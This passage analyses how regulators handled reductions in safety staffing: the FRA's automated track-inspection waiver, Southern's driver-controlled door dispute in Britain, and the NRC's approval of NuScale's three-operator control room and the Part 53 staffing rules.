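The machines found about 13 times as many geometry defects as the inspectors did, in 3% of the miles. That is about 450 times as many per mile, but the per-mile figure exaggerates their advantage, because an inspector who covers the same line a hundred times a year will find nothing new on most trips. The total still shows that the machines are better at finding geometry defects. The comparison leaves out other defects that inspectors find, such as rotten ties and damaged switches.

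Norfolk Southern told the FRA that when it cut visual inspections, its inspectors found defects in switches and other special trackwork at a higher rate, because they spent less time looking for geometry faults. The railroad said they also kept finding roadbed and vegetation defects at acceptable rates. Inspectors would find more defects if they used the freed time well, but also if the switches were getting worse, and a count of defects found doesn't show which happened.

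### What the objections changed

The unions asked for more time to comment, and the FRA extended the period from 30 days to 60. It received 34 comments. Labour unions, state rail safety managers, a passengers' association and several elected officials, mostly senators, opposed the request or raised concerns. Railroads, manufacturers, grain shippers and several free-market groups supported it. A Republican senator and the chairman of the House transportation committee sent letters of support in August, after the comment period closed. *The Washington Post* criticised the administration's delay in an editorial four days before the decision, according to *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025). The FRA declined to hold a public hearing and granted a modified waiver on 5 December, a little over seven months after the petition.

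| | Railroads' request | FRA's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections (normally twice a week) | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine inspection | Monthly | Monthly |
| Ordinary geometry defect | Remedy within 72 hours | Protect within 24 hours of notification |
| Serious geometry defect | Remedy within 48 hours | Protect on notification |
| If defects exceed the limit | Restore normal visual inspections after two months | Restore them from the next inspection week |

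The critics' strongest argument was about how often people would inspect the track. The senators observed that the request would cut by up to 75% the checks for faults the machines could not detect, and that the railroads had not explained how this would reduce derailments. The FRA instead halved the inspections, to once a week. It called the railroads' proposed schedule the public's most common concern. It also noted that weekly inspection had been the most common frequency in the trials, and said that railroads should demonstrate it widely before anyone considered further cuts. Three commuter railroads had already held waivers for weekly visual inspection and quarterly geometry runs, the earliest since 1974.

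The senators also objected that trains carrying passengers or hazardous chemicals could run for up to three days over a defect the railroad already knew about. An inspector who finds a defect must immediately have it repaired or slow the trains. The FRA adopted the faster deadlines that BNSF was already meeting under its own waiver. Railroads must immediately "protect" serious defects, which they can do by slowing trains until the repair, although The Hill reported that the repair itself must be immediate. The time limit starts when a qualified employee has checked the machine's data. The waiver requires this review to be prompt but sets no number of hours, so a slow review could delay the response.

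BMWED wanted machines to supplement a full schedule of visual inspections, but it did not get its way. The senators supported its position by citing the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train at Joplin, Montana, that killed three people. The board warned against using automated inspection in place of a person examining the track. But the investigators also thought the BNSF inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. That gives some support to the railroads' argument that fewer routine trips would leave inspectors more time for trouble spots.

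It does so only if the railroads keep the inspectors. Kerchof, who preferred the new method, worried that a railroad might lay off some inspectors and give each of those remaining a territory several times larger. Too few people might then be left to check the track after a flood or in extreme heat. The waiver sets no minimum number of inspectors.

The railroads had said that the waiver would catch defects earlier, reduce injuries to inspectors and make operations more efficient. The FRA said it needed data to confirm all three benefits and invited railroads to propose ways of measuring them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), presented the decision as an expanded field test and did not mention that railroads could halve their visual inspections. The FRA had found the waiver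 consistent with safety while still collecting evidence on its main benefits, whereas in 2022 it had treated the lack of conclusive data as a reason to refuse.

### How the second weekly inspection comes back

Under the waiver's reversion condition, a railroad must stay at or below 2.0 defects of all kinds, and 0.1 serious defects, per 100 miles tested. Track standards sort lines into classes, each with its own speed limit and tolerances. An ordinary geometry defect would force the railroad to lower the track by one class, and a serious defect would lower it by two or more.

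Suppose that a railroad tests 1,200 miles:

2.0 × 1,200 / 100 = 24 defects allowed

0.1 × 1,200 / 100 = 1.2, so 1 serious defect allowed

A 25th defect, or a second serious one, exceeds the limit. The railroad must calculate both rates by the Saturday after the test. If either is too high, inspectors return to the normal schedule, usually twice a week, from the next day until the rates are back within range. A railroad that wants its waiver back before the next monthly test will have to make repairs and test again.

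The rule is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but chance plays a large part because so few defects are counted. If serious defects occur independently at half the permitted rate, a 1,200-mile test will find two or more, and the railroad will fail, about 12% of the time. If the true rate is twice the limit, the railroad will pass about 31% of the time. A group of lines with less than 1,000 miles tested fails if it has even one serious defect. Larger groups give steadier results, but a failure returns more track to twice-weekly inspection. Railroads propose their own groups and can change them only once a year.

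A railroad could cheat by slowing all trains on a line just before a test, so that fewer irregularities counted as defects, and then lifting the restriction without repairing anything. The FRA forbids this. It encourages railroads to slow trains over weak track before a test, but they must keep the restriction until they have repaired the fault, and they must be able to show records of the work. The agency can also run its own geometry cars over the same lines and compare the results.

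A more serious limitation is that both rates count only geometry defects. If inspectors miss more damaged switches or blocked drains because they visit only once a week, neither rate will rise until the rails have moved. The measure is therefore a good test of whether the railroad is repairing its track, but it shows little about how useful the second weekly visit was. Other conditions partly make up for this. Railroads must report any derailment on the covered lines within 24 hours, and the FRA can suspend the waiver if its inspectors' findings differ significantly from the railroad's.

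Each month, railroads must also report every defect, whether a machine or a person found it, and how much they have cut visual inspections. The FRA has promised to publish these reports with its own analysis. It will consider further cuts after the first year, and the waiver expires after five years unless the agency extends it.

### The first months

CSX planned to start tests on more than 4,500 miles of track on 1 July 2026, using nine instrumented boxcars, two geometry cars and a locomotive-mounted system, according to the FreightWaves opinion column *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. The press does not appear to have reported any monthly results by the end of October.

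In September CSX told BMWED that it was cutting its track-maintenance workforce. By the union's count, the company would eliminate 165 posts and furlough up to 1,062 workers, most of them until late February (Fields, 2026, *CSX union warns of major maintenance workforce cuts*). The union also claimed that CSX had reduced human track inspections by 40% in 90 days and that workers felt pressure not to report defects (America's Work Force Union Podcast, *BMWED on CSX Cutting Track Workers While Reporting Record Profits*). CSX said that required inspections and maintenance would continue and that it was matching its workforce to seasonal needs. No published figures confirm the 40% reduction or show how much of it came from the waiver. If CSX repairs less track while it inspects less often, its results will again combine the effects of two changes. If inspectors are under pressure not to report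 defects, the visual half of the monthly reports will show fewer defects than the track has.

Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on a line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, where trains had already derailed twice that year. Two more trains derailed there, on 11 August and 23 October. The railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only to supplement them. If so, the waiver did not cause either of the later derailments, but the line's record also cannot show that one visit a week is enough, because inspectors still make two.

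## Trains without a guard in charge of the doors: the Southern dispute in Britain, 2016 to 2018

A British train operator can change who closes the doors without the kind of waiver that American railroads needed to send out track inspectors less often. In 2016 Southern, which runs commuter trains between London and the south coast, began moving that job from the guard to the driver. The guards' and drivers' unions both went on strike, and the safety regulator reported on the change only after Southern had introduced it on one route.

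### How a train leaves a platform

In the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Mick Whelan, general secretary of the drivers' union ASLEF, described to MPs how guards close train doors. He said the guard stands on the platform and looks along the train, closes the doors, checks again that nobody is caught in them and then signals to the driver. Huw Merriman, an MP who had used Southern for a decade, disputed that guards on the trains he took did this.

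Under driver-controlled operation, the driver closes the doors and decides whether the train can safely leave, usually from camera images on monitors in the cab. A second member of staff may still be on board to help passengers, but driver-only operation doesn't require one. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Driver controlled operation (DCO)*, a train may run with the driver alone if the rostered second person is unavailable on the day, provided that the route meets the requirements for driver-only operation. Southern wanted this flexibility. It replaced its guards with "on-board supervisors", guaranteed their jobs, and planned to run trains without a supervisor only in exceptional circumstances.

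The main danger at the doors is that a train traps a passenger and drags them along the platform. An interlock should stop the driver from applying power while something is caught, but it can miss small objects. In 2015 a driver-only train at West Wickham dragged a passenger, who suffered life-changing injuries, according to RSSB's *Retrofitting Power Door Options*.

### No licence to apply for

British law does not require a second person on passenger trains, whereas the American rule now requires one on most freight trains. Southern's change therefore fell under British law's general duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the safety regulator, approves the operator's system for managing safety and then inspects how well it works. The operator agrees a risk assessment for each station with Network Rail, which runs the track. The assessment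 covers factors such as the length of the trains and whether the station has staff, and the operator revisits it when the trains, the timetable or the use of the station changes. A significant change needs a more thorough assessment with some independent review.

ORR can step in if it finds a breach of the law, so a union that wants to stop a change has to either persuade ORR that the change breaks the law or go on strike.

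### What each side wanted

Southern's parent company, GTR, was introducing driver-only operation as part of its contract, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *‘No evidence’ DOO services increase passenger harm, says RSSB* (2016). The Department for Transport awards these contracts, and Mick Cash, general secretary of the guards' union RMT, accused it of mandating the change. He cited Northern, another operator, which planned to run half its trains this way although up to 70% of its stations would have no staff for some or all of the day. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, the department said that ORR was responsible for judging whether the equipment, procedures and staffing were adequate, which allowed ministers to promote the change without defending its safety themselves.

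The case for Southern's position was mostly about reliability. If a train must have a guard, the operator has to cancel it when the guard is missing, and Merriman argued that cancellations leave dangerous crowds on platforms. Whelan replied that an existing agreement already let trains finish their journeys without a guard when disruption had left the guard stuck elsewhere. Cash said that Southern's own figures implied only about five cancellations a week because there was no second person, and that the company could avoid these by employing enough staff.

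RMT's case centred on cost. In RMT's *The Safety-Critical Role of the Guard* (2016), Cash accused "greedy" train companies of weakening safety to increase their profits. The union wanted a guarantee that every train would carry a second person with safety duties. This would also give guards bargaining power, because trains could not run if they went on strike.

ASLEF argued that the driver's new task was too hard. Whelan told MPs that a driver might have about two seconds to look at up to 24 images, and could go to prison for missing a trapped passenger. He cited a 2015 industry study in which, he said, drivers with 12 images would notice an incident only 90% of the time. But nobody at the hearing gave the equivalent figure for a guard, so the two methods cannot be compared on this evidence. Tom Lee of the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry-owned research body, has since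 pointed out that the national standard sets no time limit for the check and requires operators to allow enough time.

Merriman asked why drivers would strike over a method they already used on 30% of the railway. Whelan answered that Southern had tested it less carefully than the neighbouring Thameslink service had, and that ASLEF had rejected the results of tests at about 155 stations.

### What the regulator checked

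The Office of Rail and Road published its findings in *GTR* (2017) on 5 January 2017. Its staff had examined Southern's risk assessments, station surveys and test records, concentrating on services run with Class 377 trains.

Southern had run test trains after dark at every station where it planned to use the method. Platforms needed at least 20 lux of light along their whole length, and the driver had to be able to see people, including small children, in the strip of platform beside the train. Some stations were still too dark, so Southern promised either to fix their lighting before using the method there or to have station staff dispatch the trains. It had also arranged extra staff for stations where crowds might block the driver's view.

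An ORR inspector then rode with a driver between Horsham and Bognor Regis, by day and by night. Image quality varied but was always adequate, and the driver never had to leave the cab to check the doors. The inspector wanted Southern to start cleaning the camera lenses better immediately. ORR also criticised how the company had planned the change and notified staff.

ORR thought driver control could be safer than a guard in one respect. Most guards cannot watch the platform once the train starts to move, but a driver can if the monitors stay on until the train reaches about 4 mph. London Overground had worked this way since about 2014, and Southern was trying it out. Southern had assessed the danger that a driver watching a monitor might pass a red signal, and still concluded that the practice could reduce the risk to passengers.

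ORR concluded that the method met legal requirements and could operate safely "with suitable equipment, procedures and competent staff in place". Charles Horton, GTR's chief executive, said in Rail Technology Magazine's *ORR joins RSSB in saying DOO services can be operated safely* that the unions now had "no credible argument" that it was unsafe. The Transport Secretary, Chris Grayling, said there were "no grounds for the strike", according to CIHT's *Rail unions reject train operation review*. Whelan objected in City A.M.'s *Southern rail driver-operated doors* that ORR had found only that the method can be safe, not that it is.

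Whelan read the wording correctly, and the conditions mattered because Southern had not finished the lighting. But trains with guards also depend on good lighting, sound procedures and competent staff, as industry witnesses had told MPs. The conditions are therefore not evidence that driver control is more dangerous than using guards.

In April 2017 the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) followed up with *Railway Safety Principles on Driver Controlled Operation*, six principles that its inspectors may refer to when enforcing the law. None of them requires a second person on the train. ORR expects operators to consult union safety representatives about the tests and involve them in checking that the safeguards work. It also expects operators to consider which safety tasks a train could do without in exceptional circumstances, taking into account the risks of cancelling the train. ORR thereby accepted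 part of the reliability argument.

### Counting harm at the platform edge

Most of the statistics came from RSSB. RAIL's *RSSB backs DOO safety as Southern suffers latest strike* (2016) reported that on 21 June 2016, the day of an RMT strike, RSSB announced that 15 years of research had found no increased risk in dispatching trains without a guard if staff followed the correct procedures. Louise Ellman, who chaired the committee of MPs, pointed out that in its research of March 2015 RSSB had called the method only "safety neutral", and that this depended on a range of precautions. RSSB's George Bearfield did not think the more confident statement was based on any new research. After repeated questions, he agreed that the method was safe provided that operators carried out the local risk assessments.

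RSSB then compared accidents from 2010 to 2015. It measures harm in "fatalities and weighted injuries", which counts each injury as a fraction of a death. *Driver-only trains*, a 2019 feature by Lo, reports that the rate of harm at the platform was 1.35 per billion passenger journeys for trains with a conductor and 0.87 for driver-controlled trains.

The lower figure does not show that removing guards makes platforms safer, because the two methods are used on different lines. In RSSB's figures, assaults also did more harm on trains with conductors, but RSSB considered it "not tenable" that conductors make assaults more likely. It suggested instead that regions differ and that passengers may report more assaults when there is a conductor to tell. Regional differences could distort the platform figures in the same way. In RAIL's *No difference in risk for DCO, says RSSB*, Bearfield said that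 the risks were too low to distinguish any meaningful difference between the methods and that the two were therefore "equally safe", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

The low level of harm is better evidence than the comparison. If every train carried 200 passengers, driver-controlled trains would make millions of trips for each death or its equivalent in injuries:

1 / (0.87 × 10⁻⁹) / 200 ≈ 5.7 million trips

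So even a guard who prevented all these accidents would prevent very little harm per trip. Many of them also have little to do with closing the doors. The railway journalist Philip Haigh gives RSSB's harm scores for each kind of boarding and alighting accident over five years. Being caught in the doors scored 0.6 to 0.7, falls between train and platform 1.3 to 1.9, and other accidents, mostly trips, 3.5 to 4.8 in total. Door accidents accounted for roughly a tenth of the harm.

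### The strikes and the drivers' deal

RMT's strikes began in April 2016, and neither RSSB's statement nor ORR's report ended the dispute. ASLEF settled with Southern in November 2017, after 18 months. Lo reports that drivers got a pay rise of 28.5% over five years, or about 5% a year. Southern also promised to have a second safety-trained person on every train the deal covered, except in exceptional circumstances. Whelan said this person would have the skills to evacuate passengers.

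The drivers would still control the doors. ASLEF probably thought the task was risky but acceptable with higher pay and some help in an emergency. If the union had believed that no driver could check the monitors safely, a pay rise and a colleague elsewhere on the train would not have solved the problem.

RMT called the deal "shoddy" and was still campaigning in 2019. But it accepted driver-controlled doors at another operator, Greater Anglia, where most of the affected services still cannot run without a guard. This suggests RMT cared more about guaranteeing a second person on board than about who closed the doors. ASLEF was in a stronger position at Southern because every train still needed a driver, while the new supervisors had become optional.

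### After the doors close

ORR's published findings were about dispatch, but much of the unions' case was about what happens between stations. Cash read MPs an account by a guard whose train had crashed at Watford. The driver could not get back to the passengers, so the guard walked through the train to calm them and placed clips on the track to protect the line. When some passengers opened an emergency release on the side where another train had been approaching, the guard told them to stay on board. Merriman pointed out that the driver, although trapped in the cab, had sent the emergency call that stopped other trains. Both the driver and the guard seem to have been useful, and the driver could not have done what the guard did.

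In 2014 a driver at Sutton Weaver in Cheshire left his cab to look at damaged overhead wires and received a severe electric shock. He had called the guard to the cab first, and the guard contacted the company's control room afterwards, according to RMT's *The safety-critical role of the guard*. Like the stories that American train crews told the FRA, these cases show that a second person can help, but not how often one does.

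The second person's training matters too. Cash said that guards trained for up to six months and supervisors for four weeks, and that supervisors were not qualified to go onto the track. He described an incident at Crawley in which a train's door equipment failed and a manager told the supervisor to act as a guard. That supervisor was a trained guard, but a newly recruited one would not have known what to do. Bainbridge feared a similar problem with the second generation of plant operators.

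Graham Stringer, another MP, asked whether a disabled passenger in a crash would be as safe with only a driver on board. Bearfield eventually said that the difference would probably be negligible in many cases but would depend on the accident. He explained that the assessment would test whether it was reasonably practicable to provide another person. Under that test, an operator may accept a small extra risk if removing it would cost too much. This can be a sensible way to spend a safety budget, but it does not mean that the second person adds nothing to safety.

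The evidence has a larger gap on access for disabled passengers. RSSB's measure counts deaths and injuries, so it leaves out a wheelchair user who cannot board at an unstaffed station because nobody is there to help. Southern had told its supervisors to get off at stations and make sure that vulnerable passengers could board, but this helps only when the train has a supervisor. Southern reportedly ran 15,000 trains without a second person between introducing the change in 2017 and April 2019. That is more than 100 a week, compared with the five cancellations a week that Cash had mentioned. RMT called the result discrimination against disabled passengers. Better trains and platforms could solve part of the problem, and under ORR's principles operators should consider step-free access that passengers can use without help.

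### The argument moves to Chiltern

RSSB concluded in 2018 that driver dispatch was "unquestionably safe according to all criteria", as The Independent reported, and ORR still says that Southern's version fully meets the legal requirements. Passengers still get trapped and dragged by trains without guards. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2024* covers such accidents at two London Underground stations and an investigation into another on the Elizabeth line. The investigators often find lessons in the final safety check and its supporting technology. A few accidents on busy urban lines are not enough to establish whether guards would have done better, but they confirm that the danger remains even with cameras.

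The government has not changed its policy. RMT members at Chiltern Railways called 24-hour strikes for 10 and 17 October 2026 over plans for drivers to control the doors on the new East West Rail line, according to LBC's *Delay fears for East West Rail launch as staff to strike*. As at Southern, the union wanted a guarantee that the second person on the train would keep a safety role. The Department for Transport replied that Chiltern had run most of its network this way for decades, under a "model approved by the independent rail regulator". That description is loose, because the regulator, ORR, approves an operator's safety system and leaves the operator to assess each route. RMT blamed private profit in 2016, but that no longer explains Chiltern's position, since the company had become publicly owned only weeks earlier. Chiltern expected to run the "vast majority" of its trains on the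 strike days.

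## Smaller control-room crews for new nuclear reactors in the United States

An American nuclear plant needs the regulator's permission to run with fewer control-room operators than the rules require, whereas a British train operator can largely decide for itself whether a train needs a guard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the minimum number of operators a condition of every power reactor's licence. In 2021 its staff accepted NuScale Power's plan to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with three licensed operators. In 2026 the NRC adopted new rules, called Part 53, that let the developer of a new plant propose its own staffing. Both decisions depend heavily on reactor designs that should stay safe even if the operators do nothing.

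### The minimum crew and the engineer on shift

The older staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets the minimum number of licensed operators on site, in the control room and at the controls. Licensed operators are either reactor operators, who may work the controls, or senior reactor operators, who may also direct others. The rule's staffing table covers no more than two reactors per control room, and another clause requires a licensed operator at the controls for every reactor that contains fuel. The NRC explained in a safety evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with its staffing plan, that a plant with 12 small reactors would therefore need up to 12 operators at the controls.

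The NRC required plants to add an engineer to the shift after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. Studies of the accident concluded that crews had to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal conditions. The NRC gave every plant until 1 January 1980 to put a shift technical advisor on duty. The advisor needed an engineering degree or the equivalent, with training in how the plant behaves in an accident, and would advise the shift supervisor when something went wrong.

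The advisor's position was supposed to be a stopgap until operators were better trained. In 1985 the NRC let plants combine the job with a senior operator's but did not abolish it, and by 1989 the agency was calling the advisor a "worthwhile addition". Its staff still saw a need for the position in 1993, although they thought operators' training had improved a great deal.

### From six operators to three

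In the first NuScale design that the NRC reviewed, a full plant had 12 small reactors, called modules, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, for a total of 600. In September 2015 the company proposed to run all 12 with six licensed operators, three of them senior, and its plan for that crew included a technical advisor. NRC staff watched one of the two weeks of simulator trials of this crew, and two of the seven weeks of a later trial of the whole control room. They found the six-person crew acceptable, according to *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's review of the design.

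In June 2020 NuScale asked to halve the crew, to one reactor operator and two senior operators, and to drop the advisor. One senior operator would be both shift manager and control-room supervisor, and would also start the emergency plan if necessary. Two of the three would always have to be in the control room, at least one of them senior, while the third could be anywhere on the site. If someone was unexpectedly absent, the plant could run short-handed for up to two hours while it found a replacement. Moving fuel would require another senior operator.

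Removing three control-room posts saves a plant 12 or 13 licensed operators, because each post must be filled day and night. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours a week each post takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, before counting leave and training.

NuScale began its case for the smaller crew with the reactor's design. The safety systems are passive and fail-safe, and operators don't have to do anything in any of the design-basis events, the accidents that regulators require a plant to withstand. The company's risk analysis relies on operators only in much rarer accidents, in which several safety systems fail, and then for just two simple actions. One operator can perform either from the control room with plenty of time to spare.

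### How the NRC reviewed the plan

Under its guidance, the NRC considers whether an alternative crew would protect the public about as well as a crew that complies with the existing rule, which is close to requiring equivalent safety. Accident statistics could not show this, because demonstrating with 95% confidence that serious core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without any such damage, or 2,500 years at a plant with 12 modules. The NRC therefore examined the crew's tasks and watched people perform them in a simulator.

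For the original crew, NuScale had listed the functions that keep the plant safe, divided them between people and machines, and broken the functions assigned to people into tasks. NRC staff accepted more automation than other American plants use. They noted, much as Bainbridge had, that automation can cause new kinds of error as well as prevent old ones. But they thought the alarms and overview screens would help operators keep track of the plant.

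To remove the advisor, NuScale reviewed the 32 tasks it had assigned to that position. Most were oversight tasks that the supervisor already had. The company gave the rest, such as checking a safety display or notifying outside agencies, to the other crew members.

NuScale then designed three scenarios to put the smaller crew under a heavy workload. In one, the crew could not prevent damage to a reactor core. Another combined a severe accident in one module with trouble in a second. In the last, a single event affected every module, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand. NuScale also added automation failures.

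The participants had all worked in the simulator during earlier trials. NuScale said it chose them for their availability and location, without considering their earlier performance. They received 30 hours of further training, which covered only three of the 20 events in the test scenarios. NRC staff watched video recordings of every run.

The main criterion was whether the crew completed each task correctly and within any time limit. As in the certification of airliner cockpits, the reviewers also looked at workload, which the participants rated from 0 to 100, to see whether the crew had capacity left for further complications. The last measure was situation awareness, meaning how well the operators understood what the plant was doing.

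The crews completed everything except one administrative task with no time limit, which they put aside to deal with a fault. Average workload by position ranged from 10 to 28. The highest single score was 80, a supervisor's rating of frustration during the scenario in which nobody could save the core. Situation awareness averaged 97% and never fell below 90%.

NuScale also tested the three-person crew on the three scenarios from the 2016 trials of the six-person crew. The smaller crew met all the time limits, with a similar workload and an average situation awareness score of 93%, the same as in 2016. The pilots' union had wanted this kind of comparison for the DC-9-80 but never got it. Crew size was not the only difference between the trials, because NuScale had improved the displays and procedures since 2016. It had also not kept the old scenarios secure, although the NRC thought it unlikely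 that anyone had looked at them.

### How far the simulator evidence goes

Two crews appear to have taken part. If each ran the three new scenarios once, six successes in a row would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 39%, by the formula used earlier for driverless cars. Adding six successful runs of the old scenarios lowers that limit only to 22%. The trials alone therefore could not have shown that three operators are as safe as six. These percentages are not estimates of how often a crew would fail in practice, because the scenarios were much harder than an ordinary shift.

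A simulator also behaves as its designers expect the reactor to behave. The NRC checked that it reproduced the plant's expected responses, which is the right test for training and for measuring workload. But if the designers have misunderstood something about the reactor, the simulator will contain the same mistake. The crew at Three Mile Island responded badly because it misunderstood what the plant was doing, and crews cannot use a simulator to rehearse accidents that nobody has anticipated.

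The scenarios were also busy, whereas most shifts are quiet, so the trials could not test for the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described. Such lapses are less dangerous with NuScale's design, because a bored operator's late reaction to a design-basis event should not make the event worse.

The NRC challenged the trials as unrealistic in one respect, because all three operators were in the control room from the start, although the plan lets one of them be elsewhere on the site. NuScale replied that the other two could begin work at once and leave emergency paperwork until their colleague returned. The NRC staff accepted this because one person could perform either of the two important actions.

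The approval therefore depends more on the reactor than on the crew. If the reactor needs no help from operators in a design-basis event, as claimed, having three operators instead of six matters little in those accidents. Six successful simulator runs offer little reassurance if that claim is wrong.

### Doing without the advisor

NuScale pointed out that the NRC had said in its 1980 guidance that it expected plants to drop the advisor once operators were better qualified and control rooms better designed. The staff replied that the NRC had since decided to keep the position, and that better training alone was not enough reason to remove it. They agreed to remove it because of the training combined with the passive design and the new control room.

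At an older plant, the advisor typically gathers readings from several instruments to check that critical safety functions are still working. NuScale's control room monitors these functions continuously and shows their status at a glance. It also alerts the crew when conditions call for an emergency declaration and selects the procedures that apply. Operators respond to the symptoms on the displays without having to diagnose the accident first.

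The advisor's independence is harder to replace. Under the new plan, the second senior operator gives the supervisor a second opinion, and the NRC saw in the trials that this operator had time to do so. But the operator also works at the controls and has the same training and displays as the supervisor, and so is more likely to make the same mistake than an engineer who takes no part in the work.

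Nobody on a NuScale shift would need a technical degree. The NRC reasoned that the reactor gives the crew time to call engineers who are not on shift. That works well in a slow accident that the crew recognises as strange, but a crew confident in a wrong explanation may not call anyone.

### What NuScale still lacks

The staff approved the plan on 26 May 2021, less than a year after NuScale submitted it. They found "reasonable assurance" that three operators were enough. Future owners can cite the plan as a technical argument when they ask for an exemption from 50.54(m), or from the six-operator minimum that the NRC was then proposing for plants using NuScale's certified design. They also need an exemption from the requirement to train technical advisors. The approval alone did not permit any plant to run with three operators.

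An owner must show that the finished design still requires no operator action in design-basis events and has only two important human actions, both easy to recognise and within one operator's ability. The control room must keep the displays, alarms and linked procedures that the crews used in the trials. Operators must learn the relevant physics and engineering, and how to limit core damage. If the owner changes the assumptions behind the trials, for example by directing refuelling from the control room or putting the operators on the fire brigade, it must also reassess the crew's workload.

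These conditions mattered almost immediately because the simulator represented 50-megawatt modules, and by August 2020 NuScale was planning 60-megawatt ones. A more powerful reactor might behave differently in an accident and need an operator to step in. The approval would not cover such a reactor without further analysis.

None of the listed conditions provides for a return to a larger crew. No NuScale plant appears to have begun operating by October 2026, so there is no service record by which to judge the smaller crew.

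### Staffing under Part 53

Exemptions are a cumbersome way to license reactors that differ from older ones in most respects. The NRC staff paper *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) explained why the agency wanted a different approach. Many new designs are small, so they contain less radioactive material that could escape. Passive safety systems keep working if the power goes out or an operator forgets something, although a mechanical or structural fault or sabotage can still make them fail. The staff also considered how to evaluate plants with no licensed operators.

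The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors, in late March 2026 and published it on 30 March, after nearly six years of work, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The rule took effect 30 days later. Developers may use it or stay with the older rules.

Part 53 has no equivalent of the old staffing table, as NRC (2026) confirmed in its replies to public comments. The applicant proposes the number, positions and qualifications of its operators and supports them with analysis of the work. If the NRC approves the plan, it becomes that plant's minimum staffing requirement under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*. The applicant must still justify its staffing but no longer has to ask for an exemption.

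The requirement for a technical advisor remains in a weaker form. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires a plant to explain how its operators will get an engineer's help in any situation that their training and procedures do not cover. The engineer needs a relevant degree or a professional licence and must know the plant, but does not have to be part of the shift.

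Operator licensing is lighter for plants the rule calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five criteria. The plant must meet its safety limits without human action, and its risk assessment must confirm this. No safety function may depend on an operator. Plausible human errors must not be able to disable the safety features, and those features must not need manual operation when equipment fails. The plant's backup layers of protection must be adequate without any important human action. NuScale's design has two important human actions, which could make it hard to qualify.

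One commenter asked the NRC to let digital software and controls count towards the fourth requirement, on human error. The NRC refused because it wanted highly robust protection, such as inherent design features. A developer therefore cannot get the lighter treatment simply by replacing the operator with a computer.

| | Ordinary plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| How a person gets a licence | The NRC licenses each operator individually | The rule licenses anyone who qualifies and holds the job |
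| Who may direct others | Senior operators only | Any generally licensed operator |
| Repeat examinations | At least every 24 months | At an interval the plant proposes |
| What the NRC knows about individuals | An application for each licence, and renewal after six years | A yearly list of names |

Generally licensed operators must still be able to shut down the reactor, send out maintenance staff, judge emergency conditions and notify the authorities, according to *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, CustomsMobile's reproduction of the rule. The NRC also approves their training programme.

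The final rule appears to let operators monitor a self-reliant plant from elsewhere, provided that they can shut it down immediately from where they are. Such a plant, which handles accidents by itself, must have enough licensed operators to monitor its reactors continually, but the NRC said that it might not be continuously staffed. The NRC also said that one person may hold a licence for comparable reactors at different sites if the same company runs them all. Part 53 also allows a plant to change its output automatically in response to outside signals if it has safeguards.

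### What the industry asked for

Developers of small reactors mainly object to the cost of a crew sized for a large plant. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis by a research group that supports nuclear power, argues that operator requirements can become a main cost for small or highly autonomous reactors. This is plausible because a 600-megawatt plant can spread the cost of three round-the-clock posts over far more electricity than a reactor of a few megawatts can.

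The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked in its detailed comments on the proposed rule that one control centre be allowed to run reactors at several remote sites. The NRC changed the wording so that a licence can cover more than one facility. It refused to issue operator licences that would be valid for a reactor design at any site, because companies differ in their procedures, training and management. The institute also persuaded the agency to stop asking for specific numbers of maintenance and other support staff.

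The NRC rejected other requests. The institute wanted less detailed requirements for the design of controls and displays, but the NRC kept them and said that it already oversees self-reliant plants less closely. The institute also wanted to drop the yearly list of generally licensed operators, but the NRC kept it and said that it still needs to know who holds a licence. Another commenter thought it excessive to require training simulators for people whose actions the plant does not depend on. The NRC kept its separate training requirements for them so that every operator qualifies under uniform conditions.

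The company Hybrid Power Technologies called one of the human-factors requirements "astoundingly excessive", but it wanted a stricter rule on management, with a single manager on site every shift who had authority over everyone. It argued that nuclear plants are unusually complex to manage and that the causes of early accidents reflected this. The NRC rejected the proposal as too restrictive and will instead review how each plant divides responsibilities. Developers may still propose a shift manager but do not have to.

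New plants also avoid one source of the disputes over train guards and flight engineers, because no current operator loses a job when a company plans a new plant with three operators per shift instead of six.

### Pressure from the White House

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The order also told the agency to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the minimum the law requires, and said the committee should review only "novel or noteworthy" issues. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's account of the new rule, links the order to a provision that ends the committee's automatic review of renewals of certified designs and manufacturing licences.

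The order came too late to explain the new approach to staffing. Congress had called for a new licensing framework in 2019, the staff had set out their ideas on operators in 2021, and the October 2024 proposal already included the general licence. The advisory committee had also reviewed the rule several times. Ten months after the order, the NRC was still refusing some of the industry's requests despite political pressure.

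The order may have more influence on how the NRC applies the rule. Part 53 replaces a fixed staffing number with the judgement of NRC staff, and outside experts are most useful where a decision depends on judgement. The first application to run a reactor remotely would surely count as novel, but a later one proposing a slightly smaller crew for a familiar design might never reach the committee.

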